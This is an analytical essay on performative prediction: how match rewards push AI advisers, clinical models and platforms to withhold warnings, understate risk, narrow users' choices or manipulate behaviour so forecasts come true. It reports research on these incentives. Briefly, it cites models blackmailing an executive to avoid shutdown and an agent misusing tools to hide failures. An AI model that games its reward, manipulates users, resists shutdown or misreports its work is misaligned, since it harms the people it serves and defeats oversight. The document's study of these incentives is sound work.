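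The short horizon was a more serious problem. The centres' early results were only weakly related to the long-run effects of training, and sometimes negatively. Somebody whose training encourages her to go back to school will earn less this year and probably more later, so her decision counts against the centre even though it was good for her.

### When users want the safe option

One objection is that people often want reliable advice. For example, a student who needs a pass to keep her scholarship wouldn't want an adviser to recommend a course she has a 50% chance of failing.

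But a value reward already accounts for this. Suppose that passing any course is worth an extra 20 to her because it saves the scholarship. Course A is then worth 0.95 × 22 = 20.9 on average and course B is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, so A also earns the higher value reward. A becomes the better choice once the extra value of passing exceeds about 6.9. An adviser that earns a match reward recommends A whether or not the student has a scholarship to lose, although A is the better choice only if she does.

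"Reliable" can describe an adviser's statements as well as the option it recommends. "You have an even chance of passing B" is a reliable statement if the adviser is well calibrated. A student may want reliable forecasts and still prefer to risk taking B. The adviser can give her forecasts for both A and B and ask how bad failing would be for her, but a reward that counts only passes gives it a reason to steer the conversation back to A.

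The objection has more force when nobody can measure what a course is worth. The college can at least check a pass rate, while a poor estimate of value might reward the adviser for recommending impressive courses that most students fail. The college could reduce the harm of rewarding passes by having the student first pick the courses she thinks equally worth taking, then asking the adviser to choose among them. If passing any of them really is worth the same to her, the one she is most likely to pass is the best choice.

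## Warnings that work and are scored as wrong

A good adviser warns a student who is likely to fail so that she can avoid failing. Suppose the adviser tells her that her algebra is too weak for statistics and that she will probably fail. She finds a tutor, catches up and passes. The warning worked, but a match reward counts it as an error because the adviser forecast a fail and the college recorded a pass. If she had ignored the warning and failed, the adviser would have received the full reward.

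### The intensive-care unit

In Hudson's medical example, hospital patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. In a simpler version with the same patients, the adviser reports a single number, the patient's chance of dying, and the intensive-care unit gives extra care to anyone whose number is above 70%. Suppose the adviser's penalty is the squared error, counting a death as 1 and a survival as 0.

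If the adviser reports 90%, the risk of death without extra care, the patients get that care and 20 in 100 die. Each death adds an error of 0.01 and each survival an error of 0.81, so the expected error is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. A report of exactly 70% does not cross the threshold for extra care, so 90 in 100 die and the expected error is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13.

| Forecast | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected squared error |
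|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90 | 0.58 |
| 50% | No | 90 | 0.25 |
| 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20 | 0.65 |

If the adviser reports a risk of 70% or less, the patient's real chance of dying is 90%, and if it reports more, the real chance is 20%. No report is accurate. The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care, and 70 more of every 100 die than if they had received it.

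Hudson expects that under ordinary gradient descent the forecast would not settle on 70% but would swing back and forth across the threshold, like the forecasts for the student who hires a tutor only when her forecast is low. The steady 70% comes from a procedure that finds the best-scoring forecast, as reinforcement learning tends to do.

If the forecast is *p* and the real chance of death is *q*, the expected squared error is *p*² + *q*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is above 50%, 1 − 2*p* is negative, so a higher chance of death lowers the error. The adviser therefore scores better on the deadlier side of any threshold above 50%, provided the threshold lies between the two death rates. If the unit gave extra care above 40%, the adviser would do best by reporting slightly more than 40%, with an error of about 0.20 instead of 0.34, and the patients would get their care. But a hospital chooses its threshold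 according to how many beds and nurses it has, so it would be luck if the threshold also suited the scoring rule.

### What the adviser gains by not warning

The same arithmetic applies to the student with weak algebra. Suppose she has an 80% chance of failing if she changes nothing and a 30% chance if she gets a tutor now.

| What the adviser does | Her chance of failing | Expected squared error |
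|---|---|---|
| Says 80% in time, and she gets a tutor | 30% | 0.46 |
| Says 50%, and she isn't worried enough to act | 80% | 0.25 |
| Says 80% when it is too late for a tutor to help | 80% | 0.16 |
| Says 80% to a similar student who ignores warnings | 80% | 0.16 |
| Says nothing | 80% | None, if the college scores only forecasts it receives |

The warning that helps her gets the worst score, and saying nothing gets the best unless the college requires a forecast for every student. In that case, the adviser can understate the danger, as the intensive-care adviser does when it reports 70%.

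An adviser that waits until the deadline for dropping the course has passed can give a blunt warning that is still accurate, because the student can no longer act on it. It can also choose whom to warn. The language models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on user feedback learned to recognise the few users on whom manipulation worked. An adviser might similarly learn from students' messages which of them act on warnings, and then warn only the others.

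The scoring formula implies these habits, but nobody has yet shown that a trained adviser acquires them. The simulated forecasters in the experiments by Hudson and by Krueger and colleagues had no warnings to give. Training would also need to include many heeded warnings before it could teach an adviser to withhold them, though a tutoring programme that works would quickly supply enough.

### Good predictions, worse outcomes

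Hospitals already judge prediction models by whether their predictions match what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide harm, using an example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a medical centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats patients who gain little and turns away those who would have gained most.

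In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. A common measure of a model, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, so random guessing would get 0.5. When everybody has radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the centre starts to use the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die and the AUC rises to 0.71.

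Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They prove that some of these models harm patients. In their numerical experiments, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

A useful warning can instead make a model look less accurate. Suppose Hudson's intensive-care unit also has 100 patients whose chance of dying is 20% without extra care. Before anybody acts on its predictions, the model distinguishes these patients well from 100 others whose chance is 90%, and its AUC is about 0.85. Once extra care lowers the high-risk patients' death rate to 20%, the AUC falls to 0.5. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest calling such models "beneficial self-defeating", and warn that a hospital might withdraw them for poor performance.

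They also show that if a model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated once doctors base treatment on it, then for each group of patients either the treatment is the same as before or the change in treatment makes no difference. A calibrated forecast of 30% for a group means that 30% of its patients had the outcome under the old treatment. If the figure is still 30% under the new treatment, the group is no better off on average. Likewise, if a college adviser's warnings of failure kept matching the failure rates in the college's old records, the college would know that the warnings had not helped.

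The proofs cover a simple setting where patients differ in a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody. In a real hospital, one forecast can cover many kinds of patient, and benefit to some could offset harm to others and leave the forecast calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's and European Medicines Agency's guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which can't reveal this kind of harm.

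### Models that lose their accuracy by working

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a medical warning system is, and the better the treatment that follows its warnings, the faster the system will seem to get worse.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When the hospital later compares warnings with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Doctors may then trust it less and stop using it, even though its warnings led to the treatment that kept the patients well.

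The usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate is to retrain it on recent records, but here that can make matters worse. The new records contain many patients who had alarming signs and came to no harm because they were treated. A model trained on them without accounting for treatment learns that the signs are mild, so it stops warning doctors, and they stop treating such patients. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an account of a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, reports that retraining could improve a model at first and then degrade it further. The researchers recommended that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

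Retraining can also entrench a gloomy forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Hopeless forecasts are therefore safe for an adviser that earns a match reward, and a forecast that leads people to give up is likely to look more accurate every year.

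### The Ebola forecast of 2014

The best-known public warning of this kind came during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers*, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in community behavior. Correcting for unreported cases raised the figure to 1.4 million.

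CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared those projections with the cases reported by 27 December 2014.

| Country | Projected cases if nothing changed | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

A match reward would have heavily penalised the Liberian forecast, which was about 28 times too high. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) on the new estimates explained that the projections had described what could happen if nobody acted, but people had built treatment units, handed out home care kits and taught communities how to protect themselves.

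That is a reasonable explanation of most of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. In Sierra Leone, reported cases were about a quarter higher than the projection for a country that did nothing. Efforts to stop the disease can't explain that, so the projection there must have been too low, and the same method may have been wrong in the other country too. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review by Chretien et al. of 66 modelling studies of Ebola outbreaks, found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred. Either successful intervention or a fault that the models shared would produce that pattern.

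It is harder still to say how much of the response was due to the forecast. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (2018), a paper on an exercise for disease modellers, says it is "now recognized" that the early projections were instrumental in bringing about the response that ended the epidemic. For this it cites a 2016 paper whose first author, Meltzer, also led the forecast. He was well placed to know what officials did with his numbers, but he also had the most reason to think that they mattered.

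The 226,000 cases are an estimate for a Liberia in which nobody reacts to the epidemic at all. Without CDC's forecast, governments, aid workers and frightened villagers would still have reacted to the deaths around them. The difference between 226,000 and 8,012 is therefore at most an estimate of what the whole response prevented, and the forecast's share of that is unknown.

CDC had at least stated its condition clearly and published a second projection for a successful response. Newspapers were less careful. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) carried the headline "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", and explained only in the text that this was the worst case and that in the best case the outbreak would have "almost ended" by 20 January. In early January, CDC reported that the epidemic was continuing in all three countries, so the outcome fell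 between the two projections.

### The excuse that covers every false alarm

Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can use CDC's defence and say that the warning prevented the harm. An adviser can therefore claim to have been right whether or not the harm happens.

Suppose a college accepts this and counts a warning as correct whenever the student acts on it. Of 100 students, 20 would fail without a tutor. An adviser that warns only those 20 earns 20 points. An adviser that warns all 100, and frightens them all into hiring tutors, earns 100 points and can claim to have prevented 100 failures, though it prevented at most 20. The other 80 students paid for help they did not need. This reward avoids punishing good warnings, but it also encourages the adviser to warn students who are not at risk.

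Neither the warned students' outcomes nor the patients' can show who is right. Suppose the intensive-care adviser forecasts a 90% chance of death for each of 100 patients, all of them get extra care, and 20 die. The hospital would record the same 20 deaths whether 90% of the patients would have died without that care, in which case the warning saved about 70 lives, or only 30% would have, in which case it saved about 10.

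A single patient's outcome shows even less. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* explains that if a model gives 1,000 patients a 90% chance of dying, about 100 should survive, and their survival fits the prediction. So a patient who lives after such a warning may have been saved, may have been among the 10% expected to survive, or may never have been in much danger.

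Estimates of prevented harm have the same weakness when they rest on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. For example, *Masks and distancing during COVID-19* estimates that mask-wearing prevented 77,000 infections in New York in about a month of 2020, with a 95% range of 65,000 to 89,000. Around 14 April, the average number of people each infected person went on to infect fell from 0.72 to 0.44, and the estimate assumes that without masks it would have stayed at 0.72. If other changes in behaviour account for some of the fall, the true figure is lower, and the narrow range does not reflect this.

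### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

To tell whether a warning worked or was wrong, we need to know what happens to similar people when nobody acts. Several kinds of evidence can help show this, and the strongest is a randomised test, where one is possible.

- **What people did.** A warning can't have prevented anything if nobody responded to it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they mostly do, and the model seems to exaggerate, that may be a sign of success. If they ignored the warnings and the patients were fine anyway, the warnings were probably false alarms.
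- **Whether the response was enough.** The remedy has to be one that works, and it has to come early enough. A student who saw a tutor once, the night before the exam, owes her pass to something else.
- **Cases from before the warnings.** The adviser's forecasts for students in earlier years, who never heard them, can be compared with those students' results. This works poorly if the courses or the students have changed since.
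- **Cases in which people didn't act.** These are useful but misleading, because the people who don't act are rarely typical. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* shows that checking a model only on untreated patients can give a biased answer, since the model itself influences who gets treatment. Doctors may also have left a high-risk patient untreated because they could see that she was recovering.

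Gloomy forecasts can be tested on patients whom doctors treated anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests comparing decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or in which they gave treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome, and giving less weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced.

In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, if a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the patients whom the model rates as high-risk, a fall in AUC means that the policy is helping those patients and a rise means that it is harming them. They recommend this test only for judging a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper trial.

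### Saying what happens if nothing is done

All this evidence is easier to use when the adviser states what the warning assumes. If the adviser says only "You will fail," the student can make the warning false by acting on it. The adviser could instead say, "You have an 80% chance of failing if you carry on as you are, and a 30% chance if you see a tutor every week," a warning that stays true whichever she chooses.

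Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 as an example. Suppose governments impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a big wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Every single-number forecast is then wrong, a problem sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct, and remains correct after governments act on it. This holds only if the forecast affects the number of cases solely through the decision about distancing. If the forecast also scared people into staying at home, the pair could be wrong. Boeken and colleagues compare such forecasts to climate projections, which give a temperature for each scenario of future pollution.

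Giving both numbers also helps the user decide. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted who was likely to die soon, but doctors needed to know who would live longer with treatment. For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under each treatment, though they note that such models need very good data. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease risk in New Zealand, acknowledges that forecasts of what would have happened under a different treatment depend on assumptions that nobody can verify directly.

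The condition has to be specific. "If nothing changes" might mean that the student does no more work than last term, or that she worries and revises harder but doesn't hire a tutor. CDC's wording was clear because it ruled out both new interventions and changes in behaviour, but that situation was never likely to last. If an adviser instead forecasts what would happen if the user did what people in her position usually do, she gets a more realistic idea of what she gains by acting.

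An adviser who states the condition can still exaggerate, because the college can't check the forecast for the choice the student didn't make. The adviser could tell every student that she has a 99% chance of failing without a tutor, and no one could check that figure for the students who got scared and hired one.

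## Controlling a user's circumstances to make outcomes predictable

An adviser that keeps quiet about a risk changes only what the student hears. If it has access to her timetable, calendar or bank account, it can also change her situation, and can then steer her while reporting her chances truthfully.

- It can work through what it says. The adviser tells her that people who drop statistics usually regret it, so she stays on the course. This works only if she hears the message and believes it.
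- It can work through the options and defaults it shows her. The enrolment page lists statistics first with the box already ticked, and the form for leaving the course is hard to find. She can still do everything she could do before, but the easiest path leads to the predicted result.
- It can work through what it does itself. The adviser pays a non-refundable exam fee from her account, declines a friend's invitation in her calendar, or answers her employer's message about an extra shift. She doesn't have to believe anything, and may not notice.

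A lender whose high interest rate causes the default it predicted also works at the third level. It doesn't need to persuade the borrower of anything, and keeping the forecast secret from him wouldn't protect him.

### Why control pays before there is a forecast

An adviser that has already announced a forecast gains by making it come true. Controlling the user's circumstances can also help the adviser before it makes a forecast, by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose the adviser must forecast which of four courses a student will choose, and she is equally likely to choose each. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster's expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If the adviser removes two courses from her list, its expected score rises to 0.5, and if it leaves only one, the score is 1. The adviser benefits whichever courses remain.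 It could shorten the list in September and make its forecast in October, so anyone checking for steering in September would find no forecast that the change was meant to fulfil.

According to *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (2013), a study of shopping records, "the element of choice reduces an individual's predictability". The study describes a man whose only variation is that he eats lunch at a different restaurant every day. It is easy to predict when he eats but hard to predict where. How much an adviser gains from limiting someone's choices therefore depends on which outcomes it has to forecast.

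Removing things that might disturb an outcome has the same effect as removing options. Suppose a student has a part-time job whose shifts clash with her classes in half of all terms. She passes 90% of the time when there is no clash and 30% of the time when there is one.

| What the adviser does | Her chance of passing | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about her shifts and forecasts 60% | 60% on average | 0.52 |
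| Reads her calendar and forecasts 90% or 30% | 60% on average | 0.70 |
| Declines the clashing shifts for her and forecasts 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Accepts clashing shifts for her every term and forecasts 30% | 30% | 0.58 |

Reading the calendar improves the forecast without changing her life. Declining the shifts gives the adviser a higher score than knowing them perfectly, but she loses the wages. She might gladly accept that trade, but the score would be the same if she needed the money for rent. If a clash cut her chance of passing to 5%, accepting every shift would score 0.905, more than any other row in the table. The adviser would then get its best score by keeping her too busy to study and honestly forecasting that she would probably fail.

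### Platforms that predict and then push

Internet companies predict and influence people's behaviour, and some sell the predictions. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, ask what happens when a company uses its influence to make its predictions look good. They imagine a ride-sharing platform that hopes to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving, and the insurer wants a trial before it buys.

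The platform picks a sample of drivers and uses a model it trained earlier to predict each driver's app use in seven days' time. During those seven days it pushes each driver towards the prediction by changing the number, type and delivery of notifications. A reinforcement learning system can do this automatically if it is rewarded for keeping the driver's current app use close to the fixed prediction. At the end of the week, the platform compares predictions with behaviour and shows the insurer the result.

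Shmueli and Tafti start from a standard formula for a model's expected squared error, which has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation between people who look the same to the model. Bias is the gap between the true average for such people and the model's average prediction, which more data would not close. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the developers trained the model on a different sample. Data scientists normally reduce prediction error by building better models or collecting more data, and treat people's behaviour as given.

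If the platform intervenes, the formula becomes

expected error = new noise + (average push + bias)² + variance.

The average push is the average amount by which an intervention changes the behaviour of people of a given type. The prediction error is smallest when this push exactly cancels the model's bias and the intervention also makes people more alike. For example, if drivers of a certain type use the app for an average of 10 minutes per hour of driving and the model predicts 14, an intervention that raises their average to 14 cancels the bias.

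| What the platform does | Noise | Bias after the push, squared | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Sends notifications that raise average use to 14 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Also tailors them so that drivers behave more alike | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The model hasn't improved, but its bad prediction now looks like a good one because the drivers use their phones 40% more at the wheel. Any increase of less than 8 minutes reduces the error, so the platform doesn't have to match the prediction exactly. A more accurate model requires a smaller change in behavior, so better prediction and control can go together. If the model is already unbiased, shifting drivers' average phone use only adds error, and the platform can reduce the error only by making drivers more alike. A model with high variance is a poor basis for these interventions because its erratic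 predictions make them erratic too.

The insurer sees an error of 5 and buys the scores. It then receives predictions for other drivers, whom the platform has no particular reason to push, and the error is 26. Shmueli and Tafti point out that the buyer generally can't calculate the original error from the manipulated one. An ordinary randomised test on the platform would probably miss the manipulation too, because it would split the manipulated drivers evenly between the two groups and the effect would cancel out. The buyer would have to ask for the error from before the intervention. A college that tests an adviser on 200 students faces a similar risk if the supplier looks after those students more closely than it will look after the next 5,000.

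The trial also left the insurer worse off, because it made some drivers riskier and the insurer wanted the scores so that it could avoid risky drivers.

The scenario is fictitious, and Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. Many platforms use reinforcement learning, but usually with clicks or similar behaviour as the reward. Predict-then-modify requires somebody to make prediction error the objective, which they think could happen through malice, short-sightedness or a mistake. A college that gives its adviser a match reward has already made that choice. Their derivation covers quantities such as minutes of app use, and they leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as passing an exam, to later work. For those, they expect the platform to push users towards whichever outcome its model rates as more likely.

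### Does content selection make people more predictable?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the best way for a social media algorithm to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. The algorithm can then show a predictable user items that she will probably click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he links such algorithms to the resurgence of fascism.

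The incentive is plausible given the arithmetic above, and Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders showed how selection can bring it out. Whether real recommenders have changed what people want is a separate question. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubts that present systems do. Changing people is hard, zdgroff argues, so the gain in predictability would be too small to detect amid the noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing a preference from supplying information. A viewer who discovers a new video channel may become more predictable because she now watches every episode, though her tastes are the same.

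Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested the incentive in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Nearly all the users began at about 130 degrees, and were made to choose less randomly in two other regions, around 80 and 270 degrees. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

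The long-term recommender pushed users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. Its total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-term one. But when the same choices were valued by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The short-term recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less, so removing long-term planning doesn't remove the influence.

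To remedy this, Carroll and colleagues also estimated how users' tastes would have developed if they had seen random content. They then penalised the recommender for choices that would have suited neither those tastes nor the original ones. The long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, but the value of its choices, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21. To do this without direct access to users' tastes, they trained a model on past choices to predict how each recommender would change users. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order.

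The researchers chose the set-up so that the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they warn that this may not happen in real settings. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism is coherent, but it can't support his account of what happened over the last decade.

Experiments with real people give clearer evidence about behaviour than about preferences. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes a Firefox extension that replaced the page of website icons people see when they open a new tab. The experimenters switched between versions of the page in blocks of about five days, so they could compare each person's browsing under different versions. People explored much less when the page showed recommendations.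 This is the kind of narrowing Russell describes, but here the experimenters programmed the page, and no algorithm had learned to narrow people's browsing.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) rearranged search results on debated topics, which changed what people clicked on but had no detectable effect on how they assessed the results. In two of the arrangements, people clicked more or went further down the page, probably looking for results that agreed with them. However, slides by Franklin (2022) cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded opinions, and the participants often changed their views to match the altered record. An adviser that keeps a student's profile could similarly shift her preferences by recording that she prefers statistics, though one laboratory effect is weak evidence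 about years of use.

On this evidence, what a system shows people can narrow their behaviour, which is often sufficient to increase a match reward. The claim that deployed algorithms have already made people's preferences more predictable remains unproven.

### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how much a firm could steer people, without having to show that it does or what its motives are. For each participant, they compare her behaviour now with what it would be if the firm changed its algorithm in some way. They average the difference over everybody and take the change that makes the average largest:

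*P* = the maximum over actions *f* of the average over people *u* of E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*)].

Here *z*(*u*) is the person's current data, *z_f*(*u*) is what her data would be after action *f*, and E is the expected value. If an adviser's most influential action would change the exam result of one student in 100, its performative power over results is 0.01.

The measure, *P*, gives an upper limit on how much a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its model to past data with one that also takes account of how its model will change people. They prove that the second approach can lower the error by at most 4 × *L* × *P*, where *L* is the most that the error can change for each unit of change in the data. For squared error on pass-or-fail results, *L* is 1, so an adviser that could change one result in 100 could lower its average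 error by at most 0.04. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering and might as well concentrate on forecasting.

In one model of a market, people adapt to a firm's algorithm only as far as its service is worth it compared with the alternatives, so better alternatives reduce the firm's power over them. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. A monopolist has the most power when it can treat each person individually. Competing firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly.

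Two of the three researchers later helped measure this power on real search engines. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranged search results before the user saw them. The extension picked an arrangement at random for each search and recorded which position the user clicked, but not the search query. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, of which the analysis used 45,625. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

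When the top result stayed in first place, users clicked on it 43% of the time. When it swapped places with the second result, the figure fell to 24%. Moving it to third place reduced its click rate by 27 percentage points. On searches that brought up Google's shopping boxes, moving down one place, combined with having boxes and adverts on the page, reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. Those searches made up only 3.2% of the total.

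Position had a large effect on clicks. On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most. A search engine that earned a match reward for predicting the most popular result could therefore have put any of the top three first and been right. Relevance still mattered, and Google's ranking did help predict clicks, since Google's first choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

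The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample wasn't random. They note that the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain in its case against Google, which led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017 for favouring Google's own shopping service. The experiment measured clicks over a few months, and it gives a lower limit on how much the search engines could steer traffic. It doesn't establish whether they use that power to make people more predictable.

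### Would the adviser choose an empty room?

If users with fewer options surprise their adviser less, the best user to advise would seem to be one who does nothing. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle has faced a similar objection. The principle holds that living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise means how improbable their sensations are under their own model of the world. Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, which is known as the dark-room problem.

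Friston, Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal's model of the world includes regular meals, so a dark room becomes more surprising as the animal gets hungrier. Another reply is that an agent that looks ahead will explore, because what it learns now prevents surprises later. Critics of the first reply complain that it relabels the desires of the animal as expectations in its model.

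That reply doesn't help the student, because a match reward doesn't measure her hunger, boredom or ambition. An adviser could correctly forecast that she will stay in her room and collect its full score while she is miserable. Whether the adviser prefers the empty room depends on how the reward is calculated. Under the quadratic score, ten forecasts about outcomes with a 60% chance earn 5.2 in total, one certain forecast earns 1, and ten certain forecasts earn 10. An adviser that maximises the total would therefore fill her day with small events that are sure to happen, such as quizzes she can't fail and reminders she always ticks off. If the college used the average score instead, one certain forecast would do as well as ten, so the adviser could again get full marks by keeping her in an empty room. A reward for passing exams would prevent this, since she has to turn up and sit them.

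The reply about exploration does apply here. An adviser that hasn't yet learned how a student behaves may gain by leaving her options open for a while, because it can then discover which restrictions would make her easiest to predict. It may still restrict her later.

### What limits control in practice

An adviser has less to gain from controlling a person who is already predictable. If a student has a 95% chance of passing, an honest forecast earns 0.905 on average, so complete control could add only 0.095. People also notice when an intervention makes a service worse. A student who was free to leave would stop using an adviser that made her life intolerably dull. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly because an earlier Bing experiment, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week when users reacted to the poorer results.

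Users can leave a provider more easily in Hardt and colleagues' market model than a student can leave an adviser in a college. She can get a second opinion from another chatbot in a minute, but an adviser that has managed her calendar and messages for two years is harder to replace, and the college may require her to use it. Such an adviser can also tailor its actions to her, which gives it more power.

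The student can refuse without leaving the adviser. Some people have gone further and deliberately made themselves harder to predict. *Out of Site* (2019), a paper on tools for online boycotts, describes AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks at random on the adverts it blocks in order to confuse the companies tracking its user. Refusal works better against advice and defaults than against actions the adviser takes by itself, because the student has to find out about those actions first.

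Permissions matter most when an adviser can act on a user's behalf. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, in January 2025, and designed it to ask for approval before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. A user who approves each step can still refuse, but the adviser chooses which steps to propose and how to describe them. For example, asking a student "Shall I decline this shift so that you can revise?" makes declining the shift the default.

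Access to messages needs particular care because a model can use what it reads to put pressure on somebody's decisions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the AI company Anthropic put language models from several developers in charge of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair, and many of the models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other ways out, and it involved no match reward. Cursor's Composer is more relevant here because real users' reactions shaped its reward. It misused its tools to keep likely failures off its record, but Cursor's account doesn't describe it manipulating the users.

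The permission to change things is often the most useful one to withhold from an adviser. In the example with the clashing shifts, an adviser that can read the student's calendar but not edit it can still raise its expected score from 0.52 to 0.70 by forecasting better. It can't reach 0.82 unless she agrees to give up the shifts.

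## Forecasters who also deliver the result

A forecaster who also does the work has much more control over whether the forecast comes true than a study adviser that manages a student's calendar but can't sit her exam. A builder who estimates that a job will take three weeks and finishes in two can spend the third tidying up, and she could have met a five-week estimate too. An airline can make a two-hour flight punctual by scheduling two and a half hours for it, and a programmer who forecasts that she will fix eight bugs this week can leave the ninth until Monday. Anyone who only compares the estimate with the result would think that all three forecast well.

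### A worker, a manager and an estimate

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies how a company could get honest estimates and fast work at the same time. In the paper's model, a worker does a task and a manager estimates how long it will take. Each may know something about the task that the company doesn't. First, the worker either tells the manager what she knows or keeps it to herself. The manager then announces an estimate, *e*, and the worker does the task in a time *t*. She can't finish faster than her best effort allows, but she can work slowly, or pretend that a finished task is unfinished, up to a maximum time *T* at which the company would notice. The company sees only *e* and *t*, and scores both people on them.

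Here is a pair of scores that a sensible company might choose:

- The worker earns 2*e* − *t*. Every extra hour costs her a point, so she has a reason to hurry.
- The manager earns 100 − (*e* − *t*)². The penalty grows with the square of the error, so she does best by announcing the average time she expects.

Suppose a task done with best effort is equally likely to take 8 or 12 hours, and *T* is 20 hours. The average scores are then as follows.

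| What they do | Estimate | Hours taken | Worker's score | Manager's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate, best effort | 10 | 8 or 12 | 10 | 96 |
| Agree on a long estimate and a slow job | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Agree on the long estimate, but the worker then hurries | 20 | 8 or 12 | 30 | −4 |

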